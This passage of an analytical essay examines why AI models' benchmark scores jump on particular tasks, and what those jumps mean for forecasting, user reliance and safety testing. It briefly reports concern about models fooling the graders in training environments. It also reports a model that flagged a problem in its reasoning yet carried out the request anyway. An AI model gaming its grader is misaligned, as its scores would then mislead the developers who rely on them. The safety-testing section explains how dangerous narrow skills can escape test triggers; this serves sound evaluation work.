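The solutions still may not come from general reasoning. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that even a famous problem may yield to a small change in a known method, and that experts can take a long time to judge how much of a proof is new. A developer could also have trained its model heavily on mathematics. Lean is well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because it checks proofs automatically. Practice on many proved theorems could teach a model methods that also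 work on open problems.

Practice in Lean might raise the score without making a model better at finding mathematical ideas. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a result missing from Lean's library. A model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it within the budget gets no credit. Comparing models on ordinary written proofs of the same problems would help separate the two skills, though experts would have to check the proofs by hand.

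A model's budget can also affect its score. Astra's prices weren't public during the test, so Epoch charged its use at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so Astra had a larger budget than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405. In further attempts, some with much larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

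Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count includes work by anyone, under any conditions, so it isn't a benchmark score and isn't comparable to the two problems that models had solved two months earlier under the benchmark's limits.

The published solutions may enter the training data of future models. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated by that date had a published cutoff later than June 2026, so this doesn't affect their results. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to remove the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If a new model's training data ran to the end of October, 51 problems would remain. But the two benchmark problems that Astra solved would be among those removed, reducing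 its score to zero. A new model that solved one of the remaining problems would then appear to have overtaken Astra, even if it was no better.

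## What does a spike imply for forecasts of AI progress?

A spike shows that a model has reached a new level on one task. It is much weaker evidence about how fast later models will improve on that task, or how well they will do on other tasks.

One way to forecast AI progress is to project the recent pace of a broad measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and expect performance on all tasks to improve at roughly the same rate. Another way is to ask which domains developers will train for, following Karpathy's view that ability peaks where results are "verifiable" and "labs care".

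Suppose a model scores 30% both at reconciling accounts in a spreadsheet and at advising a manager on a dispute between two employees. A forecaster who extends a general trend would predict similar scores for the two tasks. A forecaster who uses Karpathy's explanation would predict a much higher score for the spreadsheet task, because a program can check the totals and many companies would pay for the skill.

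Karpathy treats the two conditions as separate. He thinks developers have passed over many checkable tasks because few people need them. He offered this explanation tentatively in his talk, and the four-factor formula in the written summary deserves even less weight because he had an AI model generate it.

Explaining spikes by developers' priorities can easily become circular. If we treat improvement at chess as the evidence that OpenAI cared about chess, we can explain any spike this way after it happens, but we can't predict one. A forecaster needs evidence of developers' priorities from before the scores come out, such as what training data they are buying.

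### METR's time horizon

The best-known general trend is in the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

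METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve to each model's results,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t))),

where t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of two hours would have about a 35% chance on a four-hour task, and would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes. This agrees with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure and found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

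The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated recent models' horizons on a larger set of tasks and found the same doubling time for the whole period. Recent growth has been faster, at about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post.

The newest values are also the least certain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models.

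Even within software, a single horizon can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5's horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast for a particular two-hour task therefore shouldn't start from 50% if there is any evidence about which of these groups the task belongs to.

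### How much do horizons differ between domains?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks, mostly from published scores. The levels below are for the best systems in the first half of 2025.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own software and research tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Science questions, maths contests and competitive programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
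| Operating a computer or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

These results partly support extending a general trend. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and computer use was improving about as fast as software, though from a much lower level. At one doubling every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times takes roughly two years to close. A forecaster could therefore have used progress on software to predict the pace of progress on computer use reasonably well, but would have badly overestimated the level of computer use by assuming it matched software.

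Horizons have grown more slowly in self-driving than in software. A horizon that doubles every four months, the software pace, grows 64-fold in two years, while Tesla's, which doubles every 20 months, grows 2.3-fold. Applying the software pace to Tesla would therefore have given a two-year forecast about 28 times too high. However, Tesla's software isn't a language model, and METR used data from a website that collects drivers' reports of when they had to take over. METR also thinks Waymo, a rival company, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

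Some of the human times behind these horizons are also rough. For one maths benchmark, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he used his own typical times from preparing for job interviews. METR therefore treats the result for any single benchmark as noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

The low horizon for computer use may have been partly an elicitation problem. OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer from screen images, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures. Better tools for clicking could produce a jump there with little change in the model's other abilities. METR couldn't estimate a useful horizon for video questions because longer videos were hardly more difficult for the models.

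The larger problem is that only some domains have benchmarks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve with reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks measured. If developers train most heavily on measurable tasks, benchmark trends mostly reflect progress in the domains they target. That would explain why the measured domains improved at similar speeds, and it would be a reason not to expect the same speed elsewhere.

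METR's current page still relies on the 2025 comparison for other domains, and the newest long tests still focus on software. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test Epoch developed with METR in which models try to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their code.

### What are developers paying for?

Developers' purchases broadly support Karpathy's account. Much of this spending goes on reinforcement-learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region and a grader that compares the result with a correct table. Barber and Denain's article in Epoch AI's newsletter draws on interviews and written answers from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments.

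The interviewees said that maths and programming came first. Demand has since grown quickly for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that developers concentrate on what is valuable and what they can quantify, which is close to how Karpathy puts it. But the founder sells environments, and so has an interest in predicting more demand. The interviewees were less enthusiastic about maths. One thought demand might be shrinking, and another said that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

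Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe similar priorities. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) They report that coding environments are in the highest demand, and that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, often for about $20,000 each, to train an agent to use them. Anthropic also concentrated on code but was buying more environments for computer use and biology.

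Total spending is very uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine report, says there are no good statistics. It gives investors' and insiders' rough estimate of more than $10 billion for all specialised training data in 2025. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, cites an analyst's estimate of at least $17 billion for the industry in which experts help to train models. The public figures for single developers are mostly plans. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030.

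Revenue figures are better evidence than plans. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write and grade training tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of general AI models. The Information obtained the financial document containing these figures, and 茄子 (2026) summarised it in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. The figures show that developers are buying much more expert work, but don't measure how much that work improved their models.

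Whether data or computing costs more depends on what each includes. Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments, since OpenAI's research computing alone should cost about $19 billion in 2026. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that human-made data for post-training costs more than the computing. Both could be right, because environments are only part of that data and research computing includes many experiments besides the training of a released model.

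Some purchases don't fit a strict reading of "verifiable". Gold reports that Mercor also has contracts with experts in comedy, sport and wine. No program can check whether a joke is funny, but experts can write a list of points that a good answer should meet, called a rubric, and people or another model can grade answers against it. Karpathy expects this approach to spread. He said almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested a panel of AI judges for writing. For a forecast, it is therefore better to ask how cheaply and reliably someone can grade a task than whether it is verifiable.

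Buying data also doesn't guarantee a gain. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that developers have begun to measure what purchased data adds by training models with and without it, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. It also relays claims that some buyers pay for questions just to raise their leaderboard scores. A jump from such a purchase would be no reason to forecast better performance in actual use.

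### Can developers keep adding domains?

Sceptics argue that gains from training on one domain at a time won't extend to work that is hard to verify. METR's researchers found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. A program can pass every test and still be badly designed. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. If Sutskever is right that models generalise poorly, practice on the gradable parts of a job would do little for the rest.

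People pick up small improvements as they work, and Dwarkesh Patel sees no easy way to add this ability to current models, according to Vox. A developer can build practice tasks for a widely used spreadsheet program, but can hardly build them for the habits of every office that uses it.

The usual reply is that developers don't need models to generalise like people if they can train them for any domain that is valuable enough. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and one environment company estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. At $2,000 per task, buying 1,000 tasks and training on them would cost $4.4 million. A developer could do this for 1,000 domains for $4.4 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026.

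That total assumes 1,000 tasks are enough for a domain. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the website GitHub to train one model. At 25,000 tasks per domain, the same calculation gives $110 billion. So the reply depends on transfer. Developers can afford to cover most kinds of office work if practice in one helps with many others, but not yet if every domain needs its own large collection.

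Costs could fall as models help to build the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe one pipeline that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 recorded changes to software projects. A program filters the changes, a language model writes instructions for installing each project, and automatic tests confirm that the task works. In another method, a model inserts new bugs into working programs. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* suggests that a model such as GPT-6 Astra may soon be able to build an environment for making slides, so that developers needn't buy one.

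These examples come mostly from software, where a test can reject a faulty task. Quality is harder to control in other domains. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to build copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful, and several interviewees worried about models finding ways to fool the grader. AI help therefore lowers costs most in the domains that were already easy to target.

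Reinforcement learning also needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, as the chess experiment with all-or-nothing rewards suggested. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If outsiders find that a model never completes a task in 100 attempts, a large gain from reinforcement learning in the next release is less likely, unless the developer can first teach the model with worked examples or easier tasks.

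Forecasters' records give the optimists only limited support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, but this does not show that their earlier forecasts of benchmark scores were too low.

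The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. One participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Neither record suggests that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks. The revenue results are harder for the sceptics to explain, because customers were paying for something other than test scores. But customers may have paid mostly for programming, which developers targeted heavily.

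### Steps and slopes

A forecast based on one jump can overestimate later progress, as it would have in chess. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 couldn't finish a game, but in September 2023 gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at club level. Anyone extrapolating from that jump would have expected master-level play within a release or two. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra is rated only about 350 points above gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on the same leaderboard, and it needs reasoning to reach that rating.

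Reinforcement learning helps explain why adding data once produces a single jump in performance. A model learns from a task only while some attempts do better than others. Once nearly all attempts succeed, there is little left to learn, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task at a success rate of around 70%. The developer can train its next model in the same environment, which preserves the gain but doesn't add another of the same size.

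Suppose a score on one task rises in six months by as much as a 15-point gain in general capability on Epoch's index would normally raise it. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, general improvement accounts for seven of those points, and suppose new training data accounts for the other eight. Extending the whole jump gives a forecast of another 30 points over the next year, while treating the data's contribution as a one-time gain gives 14. The 16-point difference is more than a year of general progress.

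A developer that keeps adding training data can turn sudden jumps into steady improvement for a while. This seems to have happened in programming, where developers have bought or built new coding tasks for years. Steady improvement then depends on whether they can keep finding useful tasks.

*METR Time Horizons* applies the same reasoning to the faster trend since 2024. It argues that horizons grew quickly because developers were expanding reinforcement learning from a tiny share of their computing, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that share is sizeable. In a made-up example, if total computing triples every year and computing for reinforcement learning grows ninefold, reinforcement learning's share rises from 3% to 81% in three years. After that, reinforcement learning can barely grow faster than the total. METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models, so they can't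 show whether this slowdown has begun.

### Making a forecast

A forecaster should start by separating the tasks developers are likely to target from the rest. A likely target is easy to grade, worth money to customers and something models can already do some of the time. The forecast should still include some improvement on the other tasks, because general progress also improves performance on tasks that nobody targeted. For instance, newer models did modestly better than older ones at Earthborne Rangers.

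When it isn't clear whether anyone will target a task, a single average forecast can mislead. Suppose a score will rise by 10 points if nobody targets the task and by 40 if someone does, and the probability of targeting is 30%. The average is 19 points (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40), but neither case leads to a rise of about 19. A forecast that gives both outcomes and their probabilities is more useful.

The forecaster should also write down in advance what result would change the forecast. The examples below are judgements based on the evidence above.

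| Task | Evidence of targeting | Forecast for the next year | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software faults | Heavy purchases for years | Fast gains until tests near their ceiling | Two releases with little gain on new problems |
| Routine work in office programs | Fast-growing purchases | Fast but uneven gains | Equal gains in programs that no developer has copied |
| An obscure board game | None known | Gains in line with general improvement | A large jump in an unchanged harness |
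| Managing a team | Few reliable ways to grade it | Slow gains that are hard to measure | A rubric whose scores predict how real teams perform |

The same method can test the two forecasting approaches. Before the next few releases, a forecaster could choose ten tasks that developers are visibly paying to improve and ten that they seem to ignore. The forecaster would then convert the scores into equivalent points of general capability, because some tests' scores rise faster than others' as general capability improves. If the ignored tasks gain nearly as much as the others, a general trend is the better guide. If they gain less than half as much, forecasts should depend mainly on what developers are buying.

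## What does a spike imply for relying on a model?

A jump in a model's score on one task is a good reason to try the model on that task, but it doesn't justify much trust in the model on similar ones. People often generalize this way because it works with other people. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, since schools teach fractions first. A model doesn't have to learn in that order. Its developer may have added a lot of training data for the hard skill, while the easy one was rare in the data or depended on information missing from the model's input.

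### Two easy questions

Chatbots used to count two r's in "strawberry", although some of the same models could write working programs. A model receives text as tokens, so "strawberry" is one or a few units that don't show its spelling. The model can count the letters only if it has learned the spelling from other text, and it does better if it spells the word out first.

In his April 2026 talk, Karpathy said he thought models "now patch that", but he didn't cite a test. A correct answer for "strawberry" would prove little, because so many people have discussed that word online that the answer could be in the training data. Testing a dozen uncommon words would be a better check.

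Karpathy's newer example, the car wash 50 metres away, came from a Mastodon post in February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted it had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive there, and all four recommended walking.

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated the question for Opper, a company that sells access to many models. Eleven of the 53 models correctly chose driving on a single attempt, but only five did so in all of ten further attempts. GPT-5 chose it in seven of the ten. People also get the question wrong, as only 71.5% of 10,000 participants chose driving.

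Newer models do better, at least on this question. In May, Horrocks (2026) found in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that most of OpenAI's recent models failed with reasoning switched off and passed with it on. Claude Opus 4.7, which Karpathy had named as failing, passed. But Horrocks ran each setting only once, so this doesn't show that Karpathy was wrong. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose driving, but each model answered only once. Claude Fable 5 called the question a "classic trick question", which suggests that its training data included puzzles of this kind, possibly including this one.

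A model that answers the famous question correctly may still fail similar ones. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer and miss the problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept the requests that had made a strong model fail.

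### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also correctly recommend driving in the car-wash question without considering that the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model with a habit of recommending the more cautious option would get the question right. A user can test for this by asking about an errand that doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. The right answer is then to walk, and a model that still recommends driving was probably right the first time by luck.

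Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions on this principle. The questions in each pair differ by a few words, and human raters agreed that the change reverses the best answer. The table gives results for five of the ten models, as they stood in July 2026.

| | Met the requirement when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
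| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the first column alone, but fourth when both versions count. The human figures are slightly inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

Models still had the most trouble when an object had to be present, as at the car wash. They met such requirements 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. Models chose to drive in an average of only 46% of attempts when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted.

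The researchers also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open models. Six preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. It would have passed the usual test, but it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop ten metres away.

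Adding a warning to the prompt may not fix the problem. Wu and colleagues report that short instructions greatly reduced the failures in their benchmark. But all the requests in it are impossible, so an instruction that made a model question every request would also raise its score. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first. It did no better in cases where the requirement applied, and in cases where it didn't, it wrongly applied the requirement about five percentage points more often. Only one of their 12 comparisons of this kind showed a reliable improvement, and it was small.

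### How people judge what a model can do

People form expectations about a model from a few answers, and a more capable model can mislead them more. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model's work may trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are split evenly among them, it gets a third wrong. The first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, gets none wrong, even though it is no better than the second on any question.

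Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses in an online survey to study how people make such judgements. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. They seemed to revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

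The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these revisions, and used its predictions to estimate what people would expect of eight real models. They scored each expectation as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated probability of a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A person with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). If mistakes matter as much as missed opportunities, α is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If mistakes are very costly, α might be 99 and the threshold 99%.

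Of the eight models, GPT-4 had the best average score at the 50% threshold (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. The evidence for this is weak, because the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392 and the estimates come from 500 pairs of questions. The study also used BERT's predictions of what people would expect, and nobody in the survey was judging GPT-4 itself. The study is more convincing about how people generalise.

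*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested how misplaced trust in a model affects real work by randomly assigning 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. On a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Many made a mistake by following the model, even though they were skilled people working in their own field. Because the researchers chose this problem to make the model fail, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

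People can misjudge how much a model helps them even after they have used it. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. They expected the tools to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools date from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time, but the programmers' error is a reason to measure a model's help instead of relying on an impression.

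### Safety testing

Safety testers can make the same mistaken inference about a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a system will perform in use. A jump in one field could make a model dangerous there even if its general capability is unremarkable. KinGPT, the small model trained on chess puzzles, is an extreme example of a model with a narrow skill. Most harmful projects require a wider range of skills than solving a chess puzzle does, but a user can supply the skills the model lacks, so a single exceptional skill may be enough to make it dangerous.

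Suppose a developer repeats its full set of biology tests only when a model's general index has risen by five points since the last round. If the developer buys practice tasks in planning laboratory work, the next release might improve sharply at that skill but gain only two points overall, which would not trigger the tests. A better rule would also require the tests whenever the developer adds training data in a dangerous field or a closely related one. Only the developer can apply this rule, because outsiders don't know what data it has added.

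Conversely, a poor result on one test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, or that it would do badly on a related test. The usual chat prompts hid much of GPT-4o's skill at chess. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast on the car-wash question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when given only a set of reasoning instructions called STAR. When the same instructions were inside either of two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and six of 20 with the other.

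Before claiming that a model can't do something dangerous, testers therefore need to make several serious attempts to get the model to do it, using different prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning. They should also try fine-tuning the model on examples of the task, because a user with access to its parameters could do the same. Related abilities need separate tests, because a model that does badly on exam questions about viruses might still be good at finding out why an experiment failed.

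The paired questions could also improve tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A model that refuses every chemistry question gets a perfect score if the test includes only harmful ones. Adding harmless questions that each differ from a harmful one in only one important fact would show whether the refusals depend on the danger.

Testers also shouldn't assume that a model will stop after writing a warning in its reasoning. In the benchmark of impossible requests, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, pointed out the problem but carried out the request anyway in 44.0% of cases, and declined in only 27.1%.

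### What a user can do

The most useful test for a user is to try the model on a sample of the intended work, in the software where it will be used. Karpathy says a model comes with "no manual" and users have to explore it. He suggests that they consider fine-tuning a model themselves if their task falls outside what the developer trained for.

The sample should include unusual cases. Karpathy had an AI agent build a small app where people signed in with Google and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. The agent could write most of the program, but it matched payments to accounts by email address, a design mistake that Karpathy found bizarre. A customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe would have paid and received no credits. An ordinary test, with the same address for both, would have missed the problem.

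Users should also measure errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because a single average can hide a serious weakness. Chess models, for example, make far more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. Similarly, a model that processes invoices might make errors on 2% of those in common formats but 30% of those in rare ones.

| Share of invoices in rare formats | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
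| 10% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 13.2% |

A company that measured an overall error rate of 4.8% would see a much higher rate if it took on a new group of suppliers with unusual invoices, even though the model hadn't changed. A random sample of 200 invoices taken before the new suppliers arrived would contain only about 20 in rare formats. That is too few to measure the error rate on rare formats well, because with a true rate of 30%, the standard error on 20 cases is about ten percentage points. It is better to collect 100 invoices in common formats and 100 in rare ones, and weight the two error rates by how common each kind is.

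A sample without errors doesn't prove that a model is reliable. A model that makes no mistakes on 100 independent cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). If one mistake in 50 would be unacceptable, 100 cases aren't enough, and a person should keep checking the output.

Each case is also worth running several times. A model that is right 70% of the time, as GPT-5 was on the car-wash question, will usually pass a single trial but has about a 3% chance of passing ten in a row.

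Users should repeat the whole test at each release, because skills can disappear. When Mistral replaced the default model in its chatbot in spring 2026, Horrocks found that the old model had answered the car-wash question correctly in two of three modes and the new one in none. DeepSeek's R1 failed in April and passed in May. With one run per mode, either change could be chance, but a user who relied on the answer would want to know about it.

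The average score isn't enough for comparing two releases. Suppose the old model handled 180 of 200 cases correctly and the new one handles 186. The new model may have fixed 14 cases and broken eight. If those eight are all of one type, the user can keep the old version for them or send them to a person. Many developers let business customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so they can run this comparison before switching. People who use a chatbot's website usually don't have this choice, and the model can change without their noticing.

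### What developers disclose about training data

If developers published what they had trained each model on, users would know better where to expect strengths and what to test. System cards, the documents that come with a new model, contain very little of this information. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to it, and data that Anthropic had generated. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, has a similarly general list. Neither card gives each subject's share of the training data or names the skills for which the developer added practice, so neither would help explain a jump in chess performance.

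The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The European Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training, including post-training. Developers must name large public datasets and the websites they used most heavily, roughly the top 10% by amount of content. They must also state whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models.

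If the summary for a new model listed a website that publishes chess games, and the previous model's summary didn't, chess data would become a more likely explanation for a jump in chess performance. But the template doesn't require developers to state how much text came from each site or how they filtered it, so the summary would not have revealed OpenAI's rating cutoff for its chess games.

The template has developers report the total amount of text only as one of three broad ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Adding 59 billion tokens of chess to a training set of 5.9 trillion would not change the published range. The template was mainly a response to copyright holders, who need to know whose work a developer used. Users need to know which skills the developer targeted, which they can only infer from a list of websites. Reinforcement learning makes this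 harder because developers can write their own practice tasks instead of taking them from websites.

Developers give several reasons for keeping the details secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. The first reason is easy to believe, because data is expensive to collect and a rival that knew the mix could copy it cheaply. The AI Act partly accommodates this concern by requiring regulators to take trade secrets into account. The safety argument is reasonable for a few subjects, such as dangerous pathogens, but it can't explain why a developer would hide how much chess or accounting data it used.

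The risk of lawsuits is probably another reason developers don't list their training sources, though they rarely mention it. A precise list would help authors and publishers who claim that a company used their work without permission. A summary by subject would be less risky because it needn't name any source. For example, a developer could report that it had doubled its practice tasks for spreadsheets since the last release, and users would learn more from that than from a list of thousands of web domains.

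Users would still need to test a model even if its developer disclosed all of its training data. Olmo's training data is public, but the cause of its jump in competition mathematics is still uncertain. Users who knew that a developer had added spreadsheet tasks could expect gains there, but they would still have to check whether the model could handle their own spreadsheets.
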